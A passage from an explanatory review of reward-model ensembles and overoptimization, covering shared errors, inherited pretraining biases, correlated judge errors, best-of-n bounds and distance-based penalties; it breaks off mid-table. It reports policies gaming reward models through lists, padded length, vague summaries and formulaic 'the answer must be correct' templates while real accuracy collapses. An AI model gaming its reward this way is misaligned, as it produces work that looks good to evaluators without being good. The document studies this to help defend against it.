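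That judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share their errors. To check this, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, another Google language model, which was not trained on the comparisons and judged from written instructions alone. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models. But its ratings showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point. On the news task, where only the T5 judge's results are available, ensembles brought little improvement of either kind.

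### The exploits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the optimized outputs differed from both the starting policy's outputs and the human data. They found five, using pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter models and the mean score:

- **Conversations.** Answers in list format made up about 8% of the preferred answers in the human data and about 8% of the rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, they made up roughly half of the policy's answers.
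- **Reddit summaries.** Length doubled, and so did the longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its post. In the human data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
- **News summaries.** Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary contradicts its article less often, but it also tells the reader less.

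They also trained separate policies against each ensemble member. Reddit summaries became longer and news summaries vaguer whichever member they used, but lists rose to about half of all answers with only three of the five.

The list result alone is therefore weak evidence that the members share a cause of error. If each member had an even chance of strongly rewarding lists, depending only on its random seed, at least three of the five would do so half the time. All five would do so only one time in 32, which makes the other exploits harder to attribute to chance. Because the ensemble used the mean, the experiment doesn't show how many lists would have remained under a disagreement penalty. If two members gave lists less reward, a penalty or the minimum score might have reduced the number of lists.

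### Agreement where the data say little

Several reward models can all reward summaries much longer than the ones people preferred. To explain this, Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where predictions are close to 50%, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move its outputs into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way.

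Suppose typical summaries have length 1, and quality rises by one unit per unit of length up to length 2, then falls at the same rate. The human data include only lengths near 1. Three ensemble members fit straight lines to these data, with slopes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

| Length | Mean score | Standard deviation | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

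Disagreement increases with length, but at length 4 the error is 4 points and the standard deviation is only 0.33. A stronger penalty cannot make the best length, 2, score highest, because all three members fit straight lines that differ only in slope. Subtracting m standard deviations gives a score of length × (1 − 0.082m), so longer summaries score higher when m is below about 12 and shorter ones score higher when it is above.

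Members can also agree because they start with the same weights. In the linear padding example, gradient descent changes the weights on points and paragraphs by equal amounts. Suppose pretraining leaves these weights at 0.2 and 0.6. Fitting the log only requires that they sum to 1, so training adds 0.1 to each and ends at 0.3 and 0.7. The padded answer, with one point in six paragraphs, then scores 4.5, while an honest three-point answer scores 3. Every member that starts with these weights makes the same mistake, however the comparisons are shuffled.

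A different pretraining run might leave the weights at 0.5 and 0.1. After training, they would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the padded answer would get a reward of 2.5, so an ensemble with members from both runs would disagree about padding. But if both runs learned from text in which long answers tend to be good, both might start with a large weight on paragraphs, in which case changing the random seed would not produce this disagreement.

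Real reward models also start with a new, randomly initialized final layer, which adds some variation even among members from the same pretraining run. The example still suggests a possible source of shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) names related data, architectures and preference signals as reasons evaluators share errors. Systematic mistakes in the human labels could also cause shared errors, but they need a different remedy.

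### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Of these causes, shared pretraining has the most direct evidence. In addition to the comparison of seeds by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled training runs. The study prompted reward models for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and ranked possible answers by their scores. It used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency (including freedom, success and ability) and communion (including love, family and friendship). Among ten leading reward models, agency words ranked higher in those built on Meta's Llama models than in those built on Google's Gemma models, while communion words ranked lower.

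The same difference appeared in Llama and Gemma models that had no reward training. Christian and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce each word as an answer. In all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models they compared, the probability of "Freedom" relative to "Love" was higher in the Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

We can't use the ten public reward models to isolate the effect of pretraining, because their developers often used different comparisons and settings. Christian and colleagues therefore trained two of their own with identical comparisons and settings, one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed.

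They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the comparisons mattered little. Adding more comparisons reduced the gap, but mitigating the difference between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000. A reward model built on Qwen still differed clearly from the other two with that many. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and may preserve its preferences too.

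These results concern one-word answers to questions with no correct answer, so they measure inherited preferences rather than errors. But they show that two reward models can fit the same comparisons and still differ because they started from different pretrained models. An ensemble built only on Gemma would tend to agree on communion words, partly because its members share Gemma's pretraining. Adding a Llama-based member could make the ensemble visibly disagree on those words.

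The pretraining ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues could only do part of this, because their members saw different samples of text from the same large collection of web pages. If lists or copied sentences are associated with good answers in that collection, five pretraining runs could all learn the association.

### Sharing the comparisons

Every member of these ensembles also learned from the same human comparisons. This may contribute to their shared mistakes, because PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimization than a T5 judge trained on them. But PaLM 2 also differed from the T5 judge in its pretraining, size and method of judging, so we cannot attribute the difference to the comparisons alone.

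Reward models trained on separate halves of a dataset can still make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models this way, optimized a policy against one and evaluated it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Any evidence missing from the full dataset was missing from both halves, and the two models also shared pretraining data, so their agreement may have hidden some of the overoptimization.

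Changing how developers select comparisons may remove one shared error but produce another. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or long.

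An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was long, so they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. An ensemble of these newer models could therefore agree on the wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training comparisons to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. But the DeBERTa model also differs from the newer ones in architecture and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

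### Labels that are consistently wrong

If annotators keep making the same mistake, more comparisons make ensemble members agree more closely on that mistake. Suppose two answers are equally wrong, but one admits uncertainty. Careful judges would choose the candid answer 60% of the time, while hurried annotators choose it only 40% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the candid answer should score 0.41 points higher, but a reward model trained on the hurried annotators' labels learns to score it 0.41 points lower.

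If each ensemble member is trained on its own N comparisons of this kind, the learned gap varies between members with a standard deviation of about 1/√(0.24N), which is 0.20 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000. The average error is 0.81 points in both cases.

Fein and colleagues found a bias that this mechanism could explain. When they put a phrase of uncertainty before some wrong answers, all five reward models preferred wrong answers without the phrase. When they added it to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking out the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Annotators who reward a confident tone could have caused this bias, as could pretraining on text where confident statements are usually better. Fein and colleagues did not examine the labels to find out.

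Eisenstein and colleagues' design cannot separate labeling errors from missing evidence either, because every member trained on a task learns from the same labels. For example, the human data slightly favors longer Reddit summaries. This preference may reflect a real advantage, since a longer summary can include more of the post, or it may reflect annotators who skimmed. To test this directly, researchers could have experts relabel the same comparisons and then train one ensemble on each set of labels, with the same pretrained models and seeds. If an exploit disappeared with the expert labels, the original annotators' mistakes would have caused it.

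### How different are other model families?

Combining reward models from several developers seems to vary pretraining and architecture at once. Most evidence on how much this helps comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions. Reward models usually start from such language models, so their errors may be similar, but preference training could change this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies, with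 no publicly known link, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement can arise without any shared training. If one wrong option is much closer to the truth than the others, capable models will tend to choose it independently. Kim and colleagues mention this limitation of their measure.

They also estimated that, on the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. The 7.6-point figure is the closest thing to evidence about architecture, but it probably includes some effect of pretraining, because models with the same architecture often start from the same pretrained weights.

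More accurate models also agreed more often. On the smaller leaderboard, a pair in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. An ensemble made of each developer's most accurate model may therefore have less variety than one would expect from models by different developers.

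Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities. They compare how often two models would agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models' predictions match. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are right as often as the real ones and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 70% and there are three wrong options, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. With an observed agreement of 0.64, κ would be (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

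Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. They did not establish what causes the trend.

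### Averaging and voting across developers

The value of combining models depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If k models have errors with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces the typical error by 8%, and averaging any number of similar models reduces it by at most 12%. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people, and at 0.2, averaging three forecasts would reduce the error by 32%. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

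Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer was often outvoted.

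Disagreement can still be useful when ensemble members' errors are strongly correlated. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines language models that simulate users in different countries, and attributes 58% of the variance in their errors to shared errors. Yet among estimates of differences between countries, a randomly chosen invalid estimate had more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one 87% of the time. For an ensemble with one model from each pretraining family, the figure was 88%.

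One likely reason is that 65% of the shared error was constant across countries, so it canceled when one country's estimate was subtracted from another's. A reward model's error cancels in the same way when it is the same for two responses to a prompt. An exploit is harder to catch because it raises the score of only one response.

### Mixed families under optimization

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested whether evaluators from different model families can withstand optimization against their scores. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved grade-school math problems. An evaluator read each solution, without seeing the true answer, and estimated the probability of "yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of this probability.

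When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were formulaic, with empty claims that the answer must be correct and many repetitions of the final answer.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned templates that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the solution was wrong.

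Averaging log-probabilities is a fairly cautious way to combine evaluators. If three evaluators give a solution 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the log-probabilities is equivalent to 29%. So a single firm rejection would have lowered the reward a lot. A direct penalty on disagreement might have worked better against templates that most though not all evaluators accepted, but Rentschler and Roberts did not test one.

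Similar pretraining text might explain why the same templates worked on most of the evaluators here. So might a general tendency to answer yes, which Rentschler and Roberts suspect. Shared preference comparisons can't explain it, because the evaluators followed a written question and had no common set of comparisons to learn from. One evaluator was also the policy, so the ensemble was less independent than four separate models would have been.

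Giving the evaluator a small share of the true answers helped more than adding the other evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts provided true answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse.

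## Can disagreement reveal an error that every member shares?

Rentschler and Roberts gained more from true answers to a tenth of the problems than from three additional evaluators. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August 2026 preprint by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, gives a general reason to expect this. An ensemble's scores alone cannot separate a response's quality from an error that all members make about it. Estimating that error requires either a quality measure from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

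### Splitting a score into three parts

Write the score that member j gives to a response as

score_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the response's true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is that member's individual error. Assume that the scores already have a common zero and scale, that both errors average zero over the policy's responses to a prompt, and that the errors are independent of one another. Any nonzero average can count as part of the prompt's arbitrary constant.

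The mean score of k members is q + c plus the average of the individual errors. Averaging shrinks only that last part:

Variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

Disagreement starts from each score minus the mean score. This subtraction removes q and c, since both are the same for every member, and leaves only individual errors:

Expected disagreement = (1 − 1/k) · Var(u)

If five members' errors each have variance 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.6, then Var(c) is 0.6 and Var(u) is 0.4, because the correlation in this model is the shared fraction of the variance. The mean's error variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and the expected disagreement is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. These add up to 1, the error variance of a single member, for any correlation and any number of members. Expected disagreement therefore equals the error variance that averaging removes and does not indicate how much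 remains.

Four ensembles of five members show how little the two quantities have to do with each other:

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The first two ensembles have the same disagreement, but the error variance of the mean is 8.5 times as large in the second. Members of the last two ensembles are equally accurate individually, but the ensemble with ten times the disagreement has a much more accurate mean.

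Within a single ensemble, disagreement can still help find errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five models on separate sets of prompts to predict which of two responses a simulated judge would prefer. It then sorted 37,614 new comparisons into ten equal groups by the variance of the models' predictions. Accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the lowest-variance group to 59.4% in the highest. But about 300 predictions in the lowest-variance group (8%) were wrong, and a variance threshold low enough to catch all of them would flag nearly every comparison.

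### The same scores from different qualities

In the earlier example with three responses, all five members scored response C close to 2. Those scores could be right, with quality q = 2 and shared error c = 0, or much too high, with q = 0 and c = 2. Each member's score is the same in both cases because q + c is still 2.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Suppose we choose any amount h for each response to a prompt, as long as these amounts average zero over the responses. Adding h to the response's quality q and subtracting it from the shared error c leaves every score unchanged, so anything calculated from the scores also stays the same, including the variance, the minimum and the ranking. More members or more responses don't help, because each new score also depends on q and c only through their sum.

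A method can get around this limit by making an assumption about the errors. Afrin and Shihab point to a method called CARE, which models judges' scores as a combination of hidden quality and hidden influences that affect several judges at once. If the scores have this structure, CARE can recover quality without true labels. If they don't, the estimate may be wrong, and checking whether the judges agree won't reveal the error.

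*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a similar limit for classifiers that vote. The majority is wrong only where at least half of the classifiers share an error, and a shift that all of them share cannot be detected from their predictions. Disagreement with the majority can still identify the weaker classifiers if the majority is nearly always right. Suppose there are two categories and the majority is wrong 1% of the time. If one classifier disagrees with the majority on 10% of cases and another on 4%, the first has a rate of systematic error 4 to 8 percentage points higher.

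The same work shows that random label flips create no shared shift when both categories are equally likely to flip. By this reasoning, the random flips that Coste and colleagues added in their gold-reward simulation made ensemble members less accurate without giving them a common bias.

A correction in *Wrong Together* shows with real data that disagreement can miss a shared error. For each survey question, the paper used human answers from seven countries to measure how far the average of six simulators was off. Subtracting this amount from every simulator's estimates for five other countries reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The simulators' disagreement did not change, because their estimates for each question all shifted by the same amount.

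The correction worked only to the extent that the error carried over from one set of countries to the other. It removed 12.3 points of error on the one-third of questions with the most constant error and 1.9 points on the one-third with the least constant error. A shared error measured on some of a reward model's prompts would presumably carry over to other prompts just as unevenly.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

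The effective size of an ensemble is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same error variance. For k members with error correlation ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent members (5/3.4). Their mean has 0.68 times the error variance of a single member, and increasing the ensemble to twenty would lower that only to 0.62. Adding more members could never bring it below 0.6, so the effective size cannot exceed about 1.7.

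Language models that judge responses from written instructions give similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five openly available models, using two prompts for each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

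In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at their average correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 9.1% of those their answer differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these mismatches may reflect close votes among the annotators, since Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people.

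*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined each of the 6 questions, out of 198 difficult science questions, on which four models from different families were unanimously wrong. Four of the six were real errors, and each came from a convention or heuristic that all the models shared. On one chemistry question, for example, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram. A policy can learn such a shared error. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a strict majority vote of five judges rejected most correct answers about capitals of former states, and two policies trained on that vote then refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

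Effective size doesn't show which ensemble to use, because it compares an ensemble only with its own members. On 400 comparisons in Hossain and colleagues' study, the three leading models had the smallest effective size of any group tested, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five openly available ones raised the effective size to 3.8 and lowered the accuracy to 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

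Some of the measured correlation may come from how the models were tested rather than from shared misconceptions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced most of an apparent pattern of shared errors to the testing procedure, including reused random seeds and models' preferences for particular answer letters.

### What a search can exploit

An optimizer picks responses for their high scores, so the error that matters is the winner's, which is usually larger than the average error. For best-of-n sampling from a fixed policy, Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean score of the winning response exceeds its quality, on average, by at most

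√(2v log n)

apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v is the variance of the mean's error. With v = 0.68, the bound is about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.5 for 10,000, in units where a single member's error has a standard deviation of 1.

The bound assumes that the errors are sub-Gaussian, which here means that the chance of an error above t is at most e^(−t²/(2v)), a limit that also holds for a normal distribution with variance v. Among n candidates, the chance that at least one error exceeds t is then at most n·e^(−t²/(2v)). This product equals 1 at t = √(2v log n) and falls quickly beyond it, so errors much above that size are unlikely anywhere in the sample. A slightly longer argument shows that the largest error is on average no higher than √(2v log n), and the same limit applies to the winner's average error because the winner's error can't exceed the largest one.

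With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.6 between members' errors, the formula gives a bound of 2.50 for five members, which falls only to 2.35 with infinitely many. If the errors were uncorrelated, five members would give a bound of 1.36.

The loss from choosing the wrong candidate has a bound twice as large, because the winner may be overrated while the best candidate is underrated. Both bounds are usually far from the typical outcome. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.68. On average, the highest-rated of 100 candidates is then overrated by about 1.3 and is better than a typical response by about 1.9. With 10,000 candidates, these figures are 2.0 and 3.0. Both increase, as expected when the error is independent noise.

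Measuring the variance isn't enough to justify the assumption about large errors. Suppose one response in 20,000 is overrated by 100 points. This adds only 0.5 to the variance, but a best-of-20,000 search would include at least one such response 63% of the time, and would then almost certainly choose one. With v = 0.68, the bound for that search is 3.7.

Adaptive search makes the assumptions harder to satisfy, because earlier scores influence which candidates come next. The bound still holds if, given everything seen so far, the next candidate's error averages zero and large errors remain as unlikely as before. Reinforcement learning tends to violate this condition because it makes high-scoring responses more common, including overrated ones, so the errors of later responses average above zero. In the earlier example with summary lengths, all three members are nearly accurate on summaries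 of length 1, so a bound calculated there would be close to zero for any n. Once the policy writes summaries of length 4, the mean score is 4 points too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not claim that their result covers repeated policy training.

### When extreme errors are more common

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyzed how heavy-tailed errors affect the KL penalty. They proved that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, other policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while their KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

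The construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to 1/t. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, since 1/t times t is 1. If p is the original probability of a reward above t, the KL divergence is roughly (1/t) · log(1/(t·p)). The table compares a heavy-tailed distribution, where p = 1/t³, with a standard normal distribution.

| Threshold | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal |
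|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 500 |

When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain reward with the smallest KL penalty by producing a vastly overrated response once in a thousand attempts and otherwise behaving as before. Average quality then stays about where it started, however high the average reward gets. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit.

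Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to heavy-tailed rewards than optimization under a KL penalty, which can allow unlimited gains in reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of distributions, the reward best-of-n can reach grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail and θ = 2 is the sub-Gaussian case. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies this quantity by 1.41 when θ = 2 and by 4 when θ = ½.

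Disagreement reveals extreme errors, like any others, only if the members don't all make them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences with the smaller model and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring inputs. The highest-scoring input they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These tests measured rewards rather than errors, and a stronger search might have found more problematic inputs.

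If errors are light-tailed, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. They give an example where quality has a standard normal distribution, responses within 1 point of average quality have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other responses correctly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a response with a score of 6 is almost always mediocre, because an error of 5 or 6 points is far more likely than a true quality of 6. Selecting for even higher scores still yields mediocre responses.

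*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when such a reversal occurs on problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose scores are normally distributed, right answers score higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The best wrong answer then catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

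If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, the turning point comes at about seven candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. An ensemble whose members all give wrong answers a wide range of scores would have the same turning point, and disagreement between the members would not help to find it.

### What an outside measure adds

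Measuring shared error requires an estimate of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key, a test that runs a program, a new human judgment or another reward model. Most of these are imperfect, and their errors affect the measurement.

Suppose the outside measure equals true quality plus independent noise with variance 0.5. Subtracting it from the ensemble's scores subtracts the same noise from every member's error. In the five-member example, this raises the apparent variance of the mean's error from 0.68 to 1.18 and the apparent correlation between members from 0.6 to 0.73, while disagreement stays at 0.32. The noise therefore looks exactly like an error that the members share.

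A second measure can fix this if its noise is independent of the first. For each response, the mean's error against one measure is multiplied by its error against the other, and the products are then averaged. The noise terms cancel on average, which leaves the true variance. In a simulation with four members and a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab got 1.626 from one measure with a noise variance of 1, and 0.623 from two.

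Two measures can't correct a bias they share with the ensemble. If both contain the members' shared error c, subtracting them removes c, and the estimated variance is 0.08 instead of 0.68. The shared bias makes the ensemble look better than it is, whereas independent noise makes it look worse. A gold model that shares the reward models' errors hides them in this way.

A small trusted sample can also help decide how to combine judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labeled examples per dataset to choose between ordinary majority voting and rules that discount judges with correlated errors. The procedure chose majority voting on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy. The more elaborate rules had helped only in particular settings, such as experiments that deliberately added correlated failures.

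### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first checked their search bound in simulations with up to eight members and 32 candidates. The average overstatement of the winner never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss from choosing the wrong candidate never exceeded 12%. They generated the data from the distribution that the theory assumes, so these results test the calculations but don't show whether real reward models behave this way.

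They then tested five public reward models from three families on responses from two small language models, and measured quality with a separate Llama-based reward model. In best-of-32 sampling, the amount by which the winner's quality was overstated fell from 1.19 with one member to 0.80 with four for one language model, and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But Afrin and Shihab tested only one group of four, so the improvement may partly reflect which models they added. Relying on a single outside measure of quality may also have made the estimated correlation too high or too low.

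A more careful audit used grade-school math problems, where an answer key gives the true quality of each solution. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every subset of the five reward models scored them. On average over problems and subsets, using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The table shows how many correct solutions each scoring rule chose on the 120 test problems.

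| Scoring rule | Correct solutions chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Perfect choice among the 32 solutions | 44 |

The penalty and the minimum each got one more problem right than the mean, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of these rules chose a wrong solution on more than two thirds of the problems where a correct one was available. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, so a stronger model could give different results.

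Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed bound from these data, using the answer key and the Llama-based reward model as the two outside measures. With 80 pairs of solutions, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so every bound equaled the largest value that the range of scores permits. They estimate that a useful bound would need around 100,000 pairs.

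Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as outside measures of quality, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on the math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, but we can't tell which from the scores alone, and these prompts have no answer key to check them against.

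New human judgments could settle such cases, and detecting a large shared error takes far fewer of them than guaranteeing a bound. Suppose every member predicts that people will prefer the winners of best-of-n sampling to ordinary responses about 80% of the time, so disagreement is low. If new judges prefer the winners in only 55 of 100 comparisons, the gap is 25 points, with a standard error of 5. Those 100 judgments would be enough to show that the members share an error, provided the new judges don't have the same bias as the people who labeled the training data.

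## Do measures of distance from the training data work better?

An ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that every member shares, and new human judgments are expensive. A developer can instead check whether a response resembles the training data. This check doesn't depend on the reward models' scores, so it can give a warning even when all the models agree.

Suppose the answers in a log of comparisons contain one citation on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and hardly any contain more than two. Within that range, people prefer more citations. Beyond two, actual quality falls because they crowd out the explanation. Three ensemble members learn scores of 10·tanh(kx) for x citations, with k at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, all three scores level off at 10.

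| Citations | Mean score | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Distance from the average, in standard deviations | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 0.26 | 2 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 6 | 3.0 |

At four citations, the ensemble members give almost the same score, which is 7 points too high, so a disagreement penalty would only strengthen the preference for that answer. Subtracting half a point per unit of distance from the training data gives scores of 7.5, 8.6 and 7.0, and the best answer scores highest. It would also score highest with any penalty between about 0.1 and 1 point per unit.

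But the distance at four citations would be 6 whether the extra citations hurt or helped. If quality kept rising with more citations, the same penalty would reject the best answer. Distance can show that the reward model is extrapolating, but not whether the extrapolation is wrong.

### Learning to recognize typical responses

Citations are easy to count, but a response can be unusual in many ways that nobody has listed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a second network to detect unusual responses. The idea comes from random network distillation, a method that rewards game-playing agents for exploring. A predictor network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network on situations the agent has already seen. The predictor's error is small in familiar situations and large in new ones, so the agent gets a bonus where the error is large.

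Caution reverses the sign and penalizes unfamiliar responses. It also replaces the random network with the first ten layers of the reward model. The predictor learns to reproduce the features that come out of those layers, and the penalized score is

learned reward − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

A linear version shows why the predictor's error measures distance from the training data. In the padding example, every logged answer has as many points (a) as paragraphs (b). Suppose the target network outputs weighted sums of a and b with fixed random weights, and the predictor starts with different random weights. When a = b, each output depends only on the sum of its two weights, so training corrects that sum but leaves the random initial error in their difference. The predictor's remaining error is then proportional to (a − b)². An unpadded answer with six points in six paragraphs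 has zero error, even if it is longer than any logged answer. The padded answer, with one point in six paragraphs, has an error of 25 times the constant of proportionality.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor on the Llama model's answers to training questions from GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. They then applied it to GSM8K test questions, the harder math problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from other domains. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

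| Questions | Reward alone | Distance alone | Reward and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
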